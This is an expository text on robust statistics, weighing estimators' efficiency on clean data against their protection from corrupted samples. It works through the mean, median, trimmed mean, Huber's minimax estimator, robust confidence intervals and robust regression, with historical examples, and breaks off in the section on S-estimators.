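# Using clean data efficiently while staying robust to corrupted data

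## Efficiency, robustness and why they conflict

Robust statistics is the study of methods that give useful answers even when part of the data is wrong. Most textbook formulas and machine learning training procedures assume that every sample comes from the distribution the learner wants to learn about. Real datasets rarely satisfy this assumption, because instruments give wrong readings, clerks misplace decimal points, web crawls pick up spam, and people occasionally plant false records. The bad samples are mixed in with the good ones, usually without labels to distinguish them.

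A learner can limit the damage from corrupted data by discarding samples that look odd or giving them less weight. But some clean samples look odd too, so this also loses some of the information in them. Statisticians have argued about this tradeoff for more than a century, mostly in the simplest setting, n measurements of one unknown number, where they can quantify nearly every loss.

### Clean, low-quality and corrupted samples

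A clean sample comes from the target distribution. A low-quality sample also carries information about the target, but it is noisier or less relevant. A corrupted sample may have any value, including one chosen by an adversary to mislead.

A list of temperature readings from one room can contain three kinds of data. Clean readings come from a good thermometer. Low-quality readings come from a cheap one and scatter three times as widely around the right value. Corrupted readings are numbers that somebody copied from the wrong column. Low-quality readings should get a small weight and corrupted ones should get none, but a lone 27 in a list of 21s could be either. It could even be clean, since a good thermometer is occasionally far off too.

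The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of samples that are corrupted. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gathered estimates of its typical size. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found 8–12% gross errors. Readings of seismograms by different stations had 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones. Error rates in industrial data usually ranged from under 1% to 20%, and a set of about 3,000 points with nothing visibly wrong was considered rare. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values are typical. These figures are old and describe handwritten data, but they explain why so many worked examples in the field set ε at 10%.

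### Bias, variance and efficiency

An estimator is a rule that turns a dataset into an estimate. If we ran it on many fresh datasets of n samples each, the gap between its average estimate and the truth would be its bias, and the average squared distance of its estimates from their own average would be its variance. Its mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. More data shrinks the variance, normally in proportion to 1/n, but it doesn't reduce bias caused by corruption, because the number of corrupted samples grows along with the number of clean ones.

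An estimator's efficiency is the smallest variance achievable on clean data divided by the estimator's own variance on that data, so it lies between 0 and 1. The concept comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who described it as "the proportion of the total available relevant information" that a statistic uses (Fisher, 1922). Multiplying efficiency by the sample size n gives the effective sample size, the number of samples a fully efficient method would need for the same accuracy. For example, a method with efficiency 0.8 is as accurate with 1,000 clean samples as a fully efficient method is with 800.

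One measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted samples that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It doesn't measure how wrong the estimate can be when a smaller fraction is corrupted. The maximum bias does, and is defined as the largest systematic error that a corrupted fraction ε can cause, regardless of the number of samples.

### Random contamination and the adversary

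How much harm a fraction ε can do depends on how the bad samples get in. Peter Huber's model of 1964 treats it as chance. Each sample comes independently from the mixture

F = (1−ε)P + εH,

where P is the clean distribution and H is some other distribution about which the learner knows nothing. With probability 1−ε a sample is good, and with probability ε it may be anything. H can be as nasty as one likes, but its samples arrive without regard to the clean values that happen to be in the dataset.

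Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, works mainly with a stronger adversary. All n samples start out clean, and the adversary inspects them and replaces any εn with values of their choice. Because the adversary sees the sample first, they can choose which clean values to remove as well as which false ones to add. A guarantee against this adversary also covers milder, accidental corruption. This model may be needlessly pessimistic for a laboratory with a faulty instrument, but it is about right for a public dataset that anyone can edit.

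### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The mean is the sum of the samples divided by n. The median is the middle value once the samples are in order. The trimmed mean removes the k smallest and the k largest values, then averages the rest. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) points out that the mean and the median are its extreme cases, since it equals the mean when k = 0 and the median when k is as large as possible.

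A small dataset from 1905 shows how the mean, the trimmed mean and the median differ. Cushny and Peebles measured how much longer ten patients slept on one drug than on another. Seven of the ten differences lay between 0.8 and 1.8, and the other three were 0.0, 2.4 and 4.6. The mean is 1.58, the mean after trimming one value from each end is 1.40, and the median is 1.30. Textbooks reprinted these numbers for decades as an example of normally distributed data, although, as Hampel remarks, a glance at a scatter plot shows one point far from the rest. If a typist had entered 4.6 as 46, the mean would have risen to 5.72, but the trimmed mean and the median would not have changed.

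The mean has a breakdown point of zero because a single extreme enough value can move it anywhere. The median's breakdown point is one half, the highest possible for a sensible estimator of a centre. A trimmed mean that deletes the lowest and highest tenths of the samples has a breakdown point of one tenth.

On clean, normally distributed data, the mean is more precise than the median. If the data has standard deviation σ, the mean has variance σ²/n, the lowest of any unbiased estimator. The median's variance in large samples is 1/(4n·f²), where f is the height of the density at the centre. The median depends only on how many samples fall on each side of it, so it is more precise when more of them lie near the centre. For the normal curve f = 1/(σ√(2π)), which gives a variance of (π/2)σ²/n, or about 1.57σ²/n. The median's efficiency is therefore 2/π, or about 0.64, which means that the median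 of 1,000 clean samples is about as precise as the mean of 637. A learner that uses the median to guard against corruption loses this precision even when none of the data is corrupted.

Trimming loses much less efficiency. With a tenth of the samples deleted at each end, the variance is 1.06σ²/n and the efficiency 0.94. The procedure discards 200 samples in every 1,000, but this is equivalent to losing only 57 at random, because the number of trimmed samples on each side still determines where the kept range begins and ends. The method ignores only their exact distances from the centre.

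On a skewed distribution, the trimmed mean and the median estimate something other than the mean. Hampel gives the example of incomes. If the goal is the average income of a population, the few very large values are real and belong in the calculation, so a method that removes them is biased even on clean data. The comparisons here assume a symmetric distribution, where all three estimators estimate the same quantity.

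Under random contamination, the worst H for the median puts all its samples far to one side, say the right. With ε at 10%, the median of the whole dataset then has 50 of every 90 clean samples below it, which makes it 0.14σ too high for normal data. An adversary who replaces samples can do more harm with the same ε. Replacing the lowest tenth of the clean values with very high ones moves the median to the 60th percentile of the clean distribution, 0.25σ too high. The same attack biases the 10% trimmed mean by 0.35σ, and replacing one more sample can make that bias arbitrarily large.

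None of these errors shrinks as n grows. The median's random error, 1.25σ/√n, drops below 0.25σ at about 25 samples, so in larger samples the adversary causes more error than chance does.

Theorists usually write this split as a sum. For the median of normal data with σ = 1, Kamath bounds the error by a constant times (1/√n + ε), and no method can improve on that rate. Oliveira and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the trimmed mean, assuming only that the clean data have finite variance. With probability 1−α, the error is at most a constant times (σ√(log(4/α)/n) + σ√ε). Their choice of k is roughly εn plus a term for the desired confidence, so the learner must know ε or an upper bound on it.

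Results like these establish what an adversary can do, but we can learn little about efficiency from them because it depends on the constant they leave out. An estimator can be "optimal up to constants" whether it wastes a third of the clean data or none of it.

### Tukey's contaminated normal

The mean's fragility appears to matter even in data without the wild errors that a careful analyst would spot and remove. The Princeton statistician John Tukey published an example of this in 1960. He mixed a normal distribution with a small fraction of another that had the same centre and three times the standard deviation. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) traces the idea to Tukey's colleague Charles Winsor, who had taught him to distrust extreme values, and to a disagreement among statisticians that the calculations were meant to quieten.

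Suppose the wide component makes up 10% of the samples and σ = 1. The variance of a single sample is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so the mean's variance, times n, rises from 1 to 1.8. The mean of a thousand such samples is about as precise as the mean of 556 clean ones. The wider tails barely affect the median. Its variance depends on the height of the density at the centre, which is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.1/3 = 0.933, so its variance, times n, rises from 1.57 to 1.57/0.933² = 1.80, almost the same as the mean's. Hampel puts the median already ahead at this point, but these formulas put the mean ahead by a fifth of one per cent. The 10% trimmed mean is well below both, at 1.30.

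| | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown point | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Variance × n, clean normal data | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.57 |
| Worth of 1,000 clean samples | 1,000 | 943 | 637 |
| Variance × n, Tukey's 10% mixture | 1.80 | 1.30 | 1.80 |
| Worth of 1,000 mixed samples, in clean ones | 556 | 771 | 555 |
| Largest bias when an adversary replaces 10% | unlimited | 0.35σ | 0.25σ |

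By the same formulas, the trimmed mean overtakes the mean once the wide component reaches about 1% of the data, and the median does so at about 10%. If Hampel's 5–10% is roughly right for a given kind of data, light trimming is probably a good choice, but the median probably isn't unless there is concern about an adversary or a much larger share of errors.

Strictly speaking, Tukey's wide samples are low-quality, not corrupted, because they centre on the right value and carry some information. Much of the harm they do comes from not knowing which samples they are. A learner who knew could weight each sample by its noise level and reduce the variance to 1.10. Without that knowledge, the best attainable variance is about 1.26, based on Hampel's estimate that the mean is roughly 70% as efficient as the best method for this mixture.

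Cleaning the data first doesn't help much either. About two thirds of the wide samples land within three standard deviations of the centre, where nearly all the clean ones are, so a cutoff at that distance misses most of the wide samples. The statistician Po-Ling Loh observes in lecture notes that the cleaned data can also be non-normal, because some good samples are rejected and some bad ones are kept. In simulations that Hampel describes, rules that reject outliers and average the rest did about as well as the best alternatives when the errors were far away and clearly separate, but considerably worse when the distribution had somewhat more mass in its flanks than a normal one.

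### Eddington, Fisher and two samples in a thousand

Tukey's paper also reopened an old dispute about how to measure the spread of data. In a 1914 book, the astronomer Arthur Eddington advised colleagues to use the mean deviation, which averages the sizes of the errors, instead of the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared error. With a suitable scaling factor, both estimate the σ of a normal distribution. Eddington admitted in a note that his advice went against most textbooks, "but it can be shown to be true".

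Fisher replied in 1920. Stigler (2005), in *Fisher in 1921*, describes how Fisher showed that the mean deviation does 14% worse than an estimate based on squared deviations when the data are normal. (Stigler attaches that figure to the standard deviation of the estimate, but it fits the variance, because 1/1.14 is 0.88, the efficiency usually quoted.) Among all estimates that use some power of the errors, squares were best in large samples. Fisher then worked through the case of four observations and found a stronger result, that once the standard deviation of a normal sample is known, the mean deviation adds no information about σ. Fisher later named this property sufficiency, and its discovery seemed to settle the argument for exactly normal data.

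Tukey asked how the mean deviation's relative efficiency changes when a small fraction ε of the data comes from the wide component. It rises and passes 100% when ε is only 0.0018, so about two wide samples in a thousand are enough to reverse the ranking. Kafadar notes that this threshold first appeared as 0.018 and that Huber later corrected it.

The standard deviation is sensitive to large errors because it squares them. Its precision depends on the average fourth power of the errors, and tripling an error multiplies its fourth power by 81. The two estimates can be compared by n times their variance, divided by the square of the quantity being estimated, where n is the sample size. On clean data this is 0.50 for the standard deviation and 0.57 for the mean deviation. When the contaminated fraction ε is 0.0018, both are 0.58. At 5% contamination, the standard deviation needs about twice as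 many samples as the mean deviation for the same relative precision.

This result surprised most statisticians at the time, according to Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014) in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*. Hampel adds that, of those Tukey asked, only Fisher had expected large effects. Nobody could expect to spot two mildly wide values in a thousand by looking at the data. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, stresses that Tukey cared about this point most, because gross departures from normality get noticed and the danger lies in the ones that hardly show.

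Fisher's theorem was correct, but Eddington's advice was probably better for astronomers. Even careful measurements tend to have longer tails than the normal curve. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys fitted error distributions to long series of such measurements, and for those distributions Hampel puts the efficiency of the standard deviation at between 40% and 83% of the best attainable. But a single corrupted value can make Eddington's measure, the mean deviation, arbitrarily large, so its breakdown point is zero too.

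### How deep the conflict goes

The mean is efficient on normally distributed data because each sample moves it in proportion to the sample's distance from the centre, without limit. For the same reason, one corrupted sample can move the mean arbitrarily far. Any method that protects against such a sample has to limit or remove the effect of extreme values, so it no longer makes full use of clean values that happen to be extreme. Some loss of efficiency is unavoidable as long as the learner cannot tell clean extreme values from corrupted ones.

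Hampel thought an arbitrarily small loss of efficiency could secure a tremendous gain in robustness, and this is close to the truth when estimating a single number. The trimmed mean loses 6% of efficiency and withstands errors in up to a tenth of the data. Huber's estimator, which has the smallest worst-case variance over a family of contaminations, also trades some efficiency for robustness. Huber reports Tukey's view that users of such methods should regard all efficiencies between 90% and 100% as nearly the same. Huber also called uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% as foolish as uncritical use of one below 5%.

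It is much less clear that the tradeoff stays this favorable when the unknown is a vector with thousands of entries, or when the samples are web pages or recordings of a robot arm. For every method used on these problems, we can still ask what information it loses from clean data and what protection against corrupted data it gains in return.

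## Estimating one number from contaminated measurements

When we estimate one unknown number from n measurements, we can calculate how much precision on clean data we must give up to protect against corrupted data. Peter Huber did this in 1964 for contamination spread symmetrically around the true value. His solution is an estimator partway between the mean and the median. On clean data, using it loses only as much precision as discarding a few per cent of the measurements. One-sided contamination is harder to handle because it causes an error that more data cannot remove.

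### Huber's loss

The mean is the number T that minimises the sum of squared distances to the samples, and the median minimises the sum of plain distances. An M-estimator generalises both. The statistician chooses a loss function ρ and takes the T that minimises

ρ(x₁ − T) + … + ρ(xₙ − T).

At the minimum, the derivatives ψ(xᵢ − T), where ψ = ρ′, sum to zero, so each one measures how hard sample i pulls on the estimate. For the mean, this pull is proportional to the sample's distance from the estimate, and for the median it has the same size for every sample. The M stands for maximum likelihood, because if ρ = −log f for some density f, T is the centre that makes the observed data most probable under f.

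Huber's loss is quadratic near the centre and linear further out:

ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k, and k|t| − k²/2 if |t| > k.

A sample's pull therefore equals its distance up to k and stays at k for larger distances. Distances are in units of the clean standard deviation σ, which we assume is known for now. A very large k gives the mean, and a k close to zero gives the median.

Equivalently, Huber's estimate is the value T that equals the average of all the samples after those more than k from T are moved toward T until they are exactly k away. A learner can find it by starting at the median and repeating this clipping and averaging until the result stops changing.

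For the ten differences in the sleep data of Cushny and Peebles, a robust estimate of σ, based on their median distance from the median, is 0.59 hours. With k = 1.345, a common choice, the cutoff is 0.80 hours and the estimate is 1.37 hours. The values 2.4 and 4.6 both count as 2.17, the value 0.0 counts as 0.57, and the other seven are unchanged. If a typist had entered 4.6 as 46, the estimate would still be 1.37 hours.

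### Clipping compared with rejection

A clean sample far to the right is evidence that the centre lies to the right. Clipping keeps this evidence and ignores only how far away the sample is, while hard rejection discards both the direction and the distance.

On clean normal data, rejecting distant samples is much less efficient than clipping them. Suppose a learner deletes every sample more than 1.345σ from the current estimate, averages the rest, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This removes only 18% of the samples, but the variance in large samples rises to 2.58σ²/n, an efficiency of 39%. Clipping at the same distance has an efficiency of 95%. Rejection is less efficient because the window of kept samples moves with the estimate. If the estimate drifts to the right by chance, the window takes in new samples on the right and drops some on the left, so the next average keeps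 part of the error.

A rejection rule can also reach 95%, but only with a cutoff at about 2.8σ. Corrupted samples just inside that cutoff pull the estimate twice as hard as any sample can under clipping. Rejection handles very distant samples better because they have no effect on the result, whereas under clipping they still pull with strength k. This matters when the contamination is one-sided.

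### Huber's minimax theorem

Huber treated the choice of estimator as a game. The statistician picks ρ to keep the variance small in large samples, and an adversary picks the contaminating distribution H. H must be symmetric about the true value, so it can add noise but no bias. An estimator is minimax if no other estimator has a smaller worst-case error over a stated set of possibilities, here all symmetric H with a given ε.

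Under these conditions, n times the variance of an M-estimator is

E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²,

as Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, explains. The numerator grows with the strength of the pulls. The denominator measures how quickly the total pull changes when T moves. For Huber's loss, a contaminating sample does the most harm if it lies beyond k, because ψ² has its maximum there, k², and ψ′ is zero. It makes no difference how far beyond k it lies.

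The adversary can therefore place all of H beyond k and still choose its shape freely. One shape makes the problem as hard as possible for every other estimator too. The density of the whole mixture is then

f₀(x) = (1−ε)φ(x) if |x| ≤ k, and (1−ε)φ(k)·e^(−k(|x|−k)) if |x| > k,

where φ is the standard normal density. Up to a constant, minus the logarithm of f₀ is x²/2 in the middle and k|x| − k²/2 in the tails. This is exactly Huber's loss, so Huber's estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimator for f₀.

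Neither player can gain by changing their choice. Maximum likelihood has the smallest large-sample variance for the density it assumes, so no other estimator does better on f₀. No other H gives Huber's estimator a larger variance, because all of the contamination in f₀ already lies beyond k. Statisticians call f₀ the least informative distribution in the set because it has the lowest Fisher information, which is the reciprocal of the best attainable variance for a single sample.

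The tails of f₀ fall off exponentially. Huber had expected much heavier tails, but another estimator could easily detect and reject samples that are extremely far away. The hardest contamination to handle looks like a slight excess of ordinary large errors.

The cutoff follows from the requirement that the area under f₀ equals 1. The middle contributes (1−ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k)), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and the two tails contribute 2(1−ε)φ(k)/k. Dividing by 1−ε and rearranging gives

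2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1−ε).

The optimal k is smaller when there is more contamination. For ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.111, and k = 1.14 solves the equation, since 0.365 − 0.254 = 0.111.

### What the protection costs

*Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* (2026) gives a closed formula for n times the variance of Huber's estimator on clean data with σ = 1:

G(k) = [1 − 2kφ(k) + 2(k²−1)Φ(−k)] / [1 − 2Φ(−k)]².

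On clean data, the ratio of the estimator's variance to the sample mean's falls from π/2 at k = 0, the median's value, towards 1 as k grows. At k = 1.14 the ratio is 1.08, so the estimator needs 1,000 clean samples to match the precision the sample mean gets from about 925.

The worst case has a simple form too. UBC's *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)*, a set of course notes from the University of British Columbia, derives it as

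G(k)/(1−ε) + εγ²/(1−ε)², with γ = k/(1 − 2Φ(−k)).

γ is the gross error sensitivity, the bias per unit of contamination when ε is very small. The left-hand term reflects the smaller number of clean samples, and the right-hand term is the noise added by corrupted samples, each pulling on the estimate with the maximum strength k. For ε = 0.1 and k = 1.14, the terms are 1.20 and 0.29, for a total of 1.49.

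In the worst case, a dataset of 1,000 samples with 100 corrupted ones then gives the same precision as 671 clean samples. A learner who knew which samples were corrupted could use the other 900 in full. No method that has to handle every symmetric H can avoid this loss of 229 samples. The median has a higher worst-case variance of 1.94, equivalent to 516 clean samples. On Tukey's milder mixture, where a tenth of the samples are three times as noisy, Huber's estimator has a variance of 1.31, about the same as the 10% trimmed mean.

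In practice, few people solve the equation for k, because they don't know ε. The usual choice is k = 1.345, which makes G equal to 1.053 and the efficiency 95%. Huber's equation gives this k as the minimax cutoff when ε is about 5.8%, which is within Hampel's range for typical data. Even at ε = 0.1, its worst-case variance is 1.50, compared with a minimum of 1.49, and any k between 1 and 1.345 stays within 1% of that minimum. As long as the contamination is symmetric, efficiency and robustness conflict only mildly, and a rough guess at ε is enough.

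### One-sided contamination and the error floor

Real errors often go in one direction. A partly blocked sensor always reads low, and people who inflate their figures push the average up. UBC's notes call the limits of the symmetry assumption obvious and serious, and describe Huber's minimax problem as "just a nice mathematical elaboration".

As described earlier, the worst H for the median lies far to one side, say the right. With σ = 1 and the true centre at zero, the median of a very large dataset is then the b that solves (1−ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, because only clean samples lie below it. This gives

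b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))).

For ε = 0.1 this is the bias of 0.14σ already mentioned.

Huber also proved that no other estimator has a smaller maximum bias. Two normal curves, centred at −b and +b and each multiplied by 1−ε, have an upper outline formed by the higher curve at each point. The area under this outline is 2(1−ε)Φ(b), which is exactly 1 for the b above, so the outline is itself a probability density. Data from it could come from a clean distribution centred at −b with a fraction ε of contamination on the right, or from one centred at +b with the contamination on the left. Because the two cases produce identical data, any estimate is wrong by at least b in one of them. At ε = 0.1, the worst-case error is therefore at least 0.14σ, and reducing it further would require information from outside the dataset.

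On clean data the median's standard error is 1.25σ/√n, which falls to 0.14σ, the median's maximum bias, at about 80 samples. Contamination leaves fewer clean samples near the centre and raises the standard error to 1.41σ/√n, so it takes about 100 samples to reach the same level. In larger datasets the possible bias exceeds the random error, and efficiency is no longer the main concern. With 1,000 samples, switching from the median to Huber's estimator with k = 1.14 reduces the standard error on clean data from 0.040σ to 0.033σ but raises the maximum bias from 0.14σ to 0.17σ.

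| | Mean | Huber, k = 1.345 | Huber, k = 1.14 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance × n, clean data | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.57 |
| Worst variance × n, 10% symmetric contamination | unlimited | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.94 |
| Largest bias, 10% one-sided contamination | unlimited | 0.18σ | 0.17σ | 0.14σ |
| Samples at which that bias equals the clean standard error | – | 32 | 37 | 80 |

Some estimators avoid the floor when the corrupted samples are easy to distinguish from clean ones. With Tukey's biweight, for example, a sample's influence first rises with distance, then falls to zero at 4.685σ, a cutoff that also gives 95% efficiency on clean normal data. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, prove that the biweight estimate converges to the truth if the corrupted samples lie ever further outside the clean range as the dataset grows. The median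 and Huber's estimator stay biased under the same condition. Methods with the same clean efficiency can therefore perform differently on corrupted data, and Klooster and Nielsen object to the common practice of tuning k as if there were no contamination. But their result depends on the distance of the corrupted samples, and an adversary is unlikely to place them where they have no effect. The biweight also requires an accurate σ, and Klooster and Nielsen show that contamination biases the standard robust estimates of it.

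### Trading bias against variance

A confidence interval is a range calculated so that it contains the true value with a stated probability, usually 95%. The standard method extends the range about two standard errors on each side of an estimate, which allows for random error but not for bias.

Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, tested how often nominal 95% intervals from Huber's estimator (k = 1.345) contain the true value when the data are contaminated. They generated 10,000 normal samples of each size and replaced a fraction of the values with contamination at 4σ. At 10% contamination, the intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with 20 measurements, 67% with 100 and 39% with 200. At 20% contamination and 200 measurements, they almost never did. Coverage fell as the sample size grew because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

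Fraiman and colleagues then looked for the estimator that gives the shortest interval with guaranteed coverage under any contamination, symmetric or not. They judged each candidate by a high quantile of its absolute error, which reflects both bias and variance. The exact solution is a complicated function, but they found it practically indistinguishable from Huber's loss with a different cutoff. The best cutoff depends on both the sample size and ε. These are their values for 95% intervals at ε = 0.1, with σ known. The clean equivalent is the number of clean samples that would give an equally wide ordinary interval around the mean.

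| Samples | Best k | Interval: estimate plus or minus | Clean equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.62σ | 10 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.48σ | 17 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.36σ | 30 |
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.24σ | 67 |

As n grows, the best k moves towards zero and the estimator towards the median. Its efficiency on clean data falls from 86% at 20 samples to 74% at 500. This loss is acceptable because random error is already small in a larger dataset and the bias is not. The benefit of more data still diminishes quickly. Even a million measurements cannot make the interval narrower than 0.14σ on each side, the width that about 200 clean samples would give.

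Fraiman and colleagues' method also avoids having to decide which outliers to delete. In a series of 66 timings of light by the astronomer Simon Newcomb, most values lie between 16 and 40 on a coded scale, but two are −44 and −2. Newcomb dropped −44 and kept −2. The textbook interval runs from 23.57 to 28.85 with all the data and from 25.74 to 28.84 without −44. Fraiman and colleagues' interval for ε = 0.05 runs from 25.78 to 28.86, almost the same as the textbook interval without −44. The modern value for the speed of light corresponds to about 33 on this scale, which is outside all three intervals. Every timing was probably slightly off, and a guarantee against 5% of corrupted samples doesn't cover that.

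### When nobody knows ε

These intervals require a value for ε, and they contain the truth less often if that value is too low. Fraiman and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 180 clean samples and 20 corrupted ones clustered 2σ above the centre. Their interval contained the truth 97% of the time when they set ε to 10%, the correct value, but 83% when they set it to 5%. The textbook interval contained it 38% of the time. Using hard rejection to remove outliers before computing the textbook interval did slightly worse, at 34%, since samples only 2σ away are hard to distinguish from clean ones.

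It is impossible in general to estimate ε from the data, because the adversary can choose H to be arbitrarily close to the clean distribution. This hardly matters for a point estimate, since the median can be computed without knowing ε and still achieves the optimal error rate of σ(1/√n + ε). An interval's width, however, has to account for how large the error could be, which depends on ε.

Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, worked out what this ignorance costs. They assume normal data with known σ, and a learner who knows only that ε is at most 5%. The interval must be valid for every ε up to that limit, but should be short when the true ε is small. Its best possible length is of order

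σ(1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))),

compared with σ(1/√n + ε) for a learner who knows ε. Even when the data are perfectly clean, the length shrinks only like 1/√(log n).

The reason is again that two different truths can produce nearly the same data. Suppose that the samples are clean and come from a normal distribution centred at 0, with σ = 1. Could they instead be 95% clean samples centred at some r > 0, plus 5% contamination that disguises the shift? The contamination would need the density

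q(x) = 20φ(x) − 19φ(x − r).

This works wherever q is positive. q becomes negative only far out on the right, beyond roughly 0.05/r, where the shifted normal curve is too high for corruption to hide the shift. Only samples from that region could rule out the false explanation, and if r is small enough, a dataset of size n will probably contain none. The largest of n normal values is around √(2 log n), so shifts up to about 0.05/√(2 log n) go undetected, and a valid interval has to include them all.

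For a million clean samples, r is about 0.01σ. A valid interval must then be at least about 0.02σ long, five times the textbook length of 0.004σ. Halving that minimum would require quadrupling log n, which means going from 10⁶ to 10²⁴ samples. The median of the original million samples is typically within about 0.001σ of the truth, but the learner has no way to prove that it is this accurate.

Luo and Gao also construct an interval that achieves the optimal rate. It works because contamination of this kind adds samples but cannot remove the clean ones. If very few samples lie above some point, the clean centre cannot be far above that point, so each upper quantile of the data gives an upper limit for the centre, and each lower quantile gives a lower limit. The interval runs between the tightest of these limits. Its constants are poor. By their formula, the interval for a million clean samples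 is about 0.9σ long, while a learner who assumes the full 5% and builds an interval around the median gets about 0.14σ. The adaptive interval eventually shrinks to nothing, which is a theoretical advantage, but at any realistic sample size the interval that assumes 5% is better.

The width of the interval also depends on details that barely affect point estimates. For the Laplace distribution, whose exponential tails are heavier than the normal's, q stays positive everywhere as long as r is below 0.05. This makes the disguise perfect, so no interval can shrink to zero even with unlimited clean data. The same is true for normal data if σ is unknown, or if the adversary can remove clean samples as well as add false ones. When the unknown is a vector, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that fast algorithms can estimate it without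 knowing ε, but a broad class of algorithms cannot efficiently compute a small region guaranteed to contain it.

A weaker adversary makes the problem easier. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) considers experiments in which some of the wrong objects get into the sample but the instrument measures all of them equally well, as when a few cells of another type end up in a sequencing run. The corrupted samples have the same normal noise as the clean ones, which makes a shift harder to disguise. On clean data with known σ, the best interval length is of order σ/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the textbook interval.

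Luo and Gao show that if the learner knows from outside information that ε is at most about 1/√n, the width of an interval around the median again shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate. For 10,000 samples, that limit is 1%. If a person can recognise a bad record by checking it, finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen records is enough to establish this limit with 95% confidence.

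## Regression with a data-driven cutoff for outliers

In linear regression the unknown is a list of coefficients instead of a single number, and corrupted samples can do more harm. Each sample is a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) with

yᵢ = xᵢ′β + uᵢ,

where xᵢ is a list of predictors, β is the list of coefficients, and uᵢ is noise with standard deviation σ. Least squares chooses the β that minimises the sum of squared residuals, the gaps between yᵢ and the fitted values. With normal noise no unbiased method has a lower variance, so least squares sets the standard for efficiency.

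In regression, the extra harm comes from corrupted values of x. A sample with an extreme x has high leverage, because a small change in the slope changes its residual a lot. Huber's estimator limits the influence of a large residual, but this influence is multiplied by x, which has no limit, so one corrupted sample can move the fit arbitrarily far. *Robust Linear Regression* (Yu, Yao and Bai, 2014) also reviews early methods that give less weight to every sample with an extreme x. These methods lose efficiency, because clean samples with an extreme x are the most informative about the slope. With p coefficients, their breakdown point is still at most 1/(p+1).

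### Least median of squares

Least median of squares, which Frank Hampel proposed in 1975 and Peter Rousseeuw developed in 1984, has a 50% breakdown point. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the median of the squared residuals. For a straight line, this means finding the narrowest band, measured vertically, that contains half of the samples. The samples outside the band can have any values.

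The method makes poor use of clean data. If we shift the band a small distance δ from its correct position, the expected share of samples inside falls only in proportion to δ², because it was at its maximum. But samples enter at one edge and leave at the other, and random variation in their numbers changes the share by an amount of order √(δ/n). The loss can't be reliably distinguished from this variation until δ² exceeds √(δ/n), which happens when δ is about n^(−1/3).

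The error therefore shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes eight times as much data rather than four times. Efficiency falls towards zero as n grows. In the simulations in *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators* (Gervini and Yohai, 2002), it fell from 0.20 with 20 samples and two coefficients to 0.08 with 1,000 samples, where a fully efficient estimator would need only 80 samples for the same accuracy.

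An estimator with a 50% breakdown point can also have large errors. Suppose x and y are scaled so that x and the noise both have standard deviation 1, and an adversary adds samples until 10% of the total are corrupted. The corrupted samples have very extreme x and lie exactly on a line whose slope is wrong by b. Their residuals from the true line are enormous, so a band around that line with half of all the samples must contain 55.6% of the clean ones, which makes its half-width 0.765. Their residuals from the wrong line are zero, so a band around that line needs only 44.4% of the clean samples. The clean residuals are more spread out around the wrong line by a factor of √(1+b²), which makes the half-width 0.589√(1+b²). The wrong line therefore has the narrower band for any b up to 0.83.

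The median, which estimates a single number, had a maximum bias of 0.14 at the same ε. The relative gap is wider for small ε, because the bias in regression grows like √ε rather than ε. Corrupting one per cent of the samples can shift the slope by 0.22 and the median by 0.013.

### What a fixed cutoff discards

In 1987 Rousseeuw and Annick Leroy suggested a second step to recover some efficiency. The learner divides each residual from the robust fit by a robust estimate of σ, deletes every sample whose standardised residual is at least 2.5 in absolute value, and runs least squares on the rest.

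However much data there is, this deletes about 1.2% of clean normal samples. The loss of information is much larger, because samples that far out account for 10% of the variance. The second fit also keeps part of the first fit's error, since the window of accepted samples is centred on the first fit. By Gervini and Yohai's formulas, the share it keeps for a cutoff t is

2tφ(t) / (1 − 2Φ(−t)),

which is 9% at t = 2.5. After least median of squares, the second fit therefore still converges at the slow rate, as Xuming He and Stephen Portnoy proved in 1992, and its efficiency in the limit is still zero. The decline is hard to notice at ordinary sample sizes. Efficiency in the simulations was 0.82 with 500 samples and 0.79 with 1,000.

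A first fit that converges at the usual rate gives a better result, but by the same formulas the efficiency is still about 0.88 if the learner starts from an S-estimate, a method described below. Deleting the most extreme 1.2% of clean samples then reduces precision as much as losing 12% at random. A much higher fixed cutoff would avoid this loss, but corrupted samples just below it would distort the fit more.

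### S-estimators and MM-estimators

Rousseeuw and Víctor Yohai introduced S-estimators in 1984. They replace the median of the squared residuals with a smoother measure of their size, the s that solves

average of ρ(rᵢ/s) = 1/2,

where rᵢ is the residual of sample i and ρ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. A corrupted sample adds at most 1/n to the average, so fewer than half of the samples cannot make s arbitrarily large. The S-estimate is the β with the smallest s.

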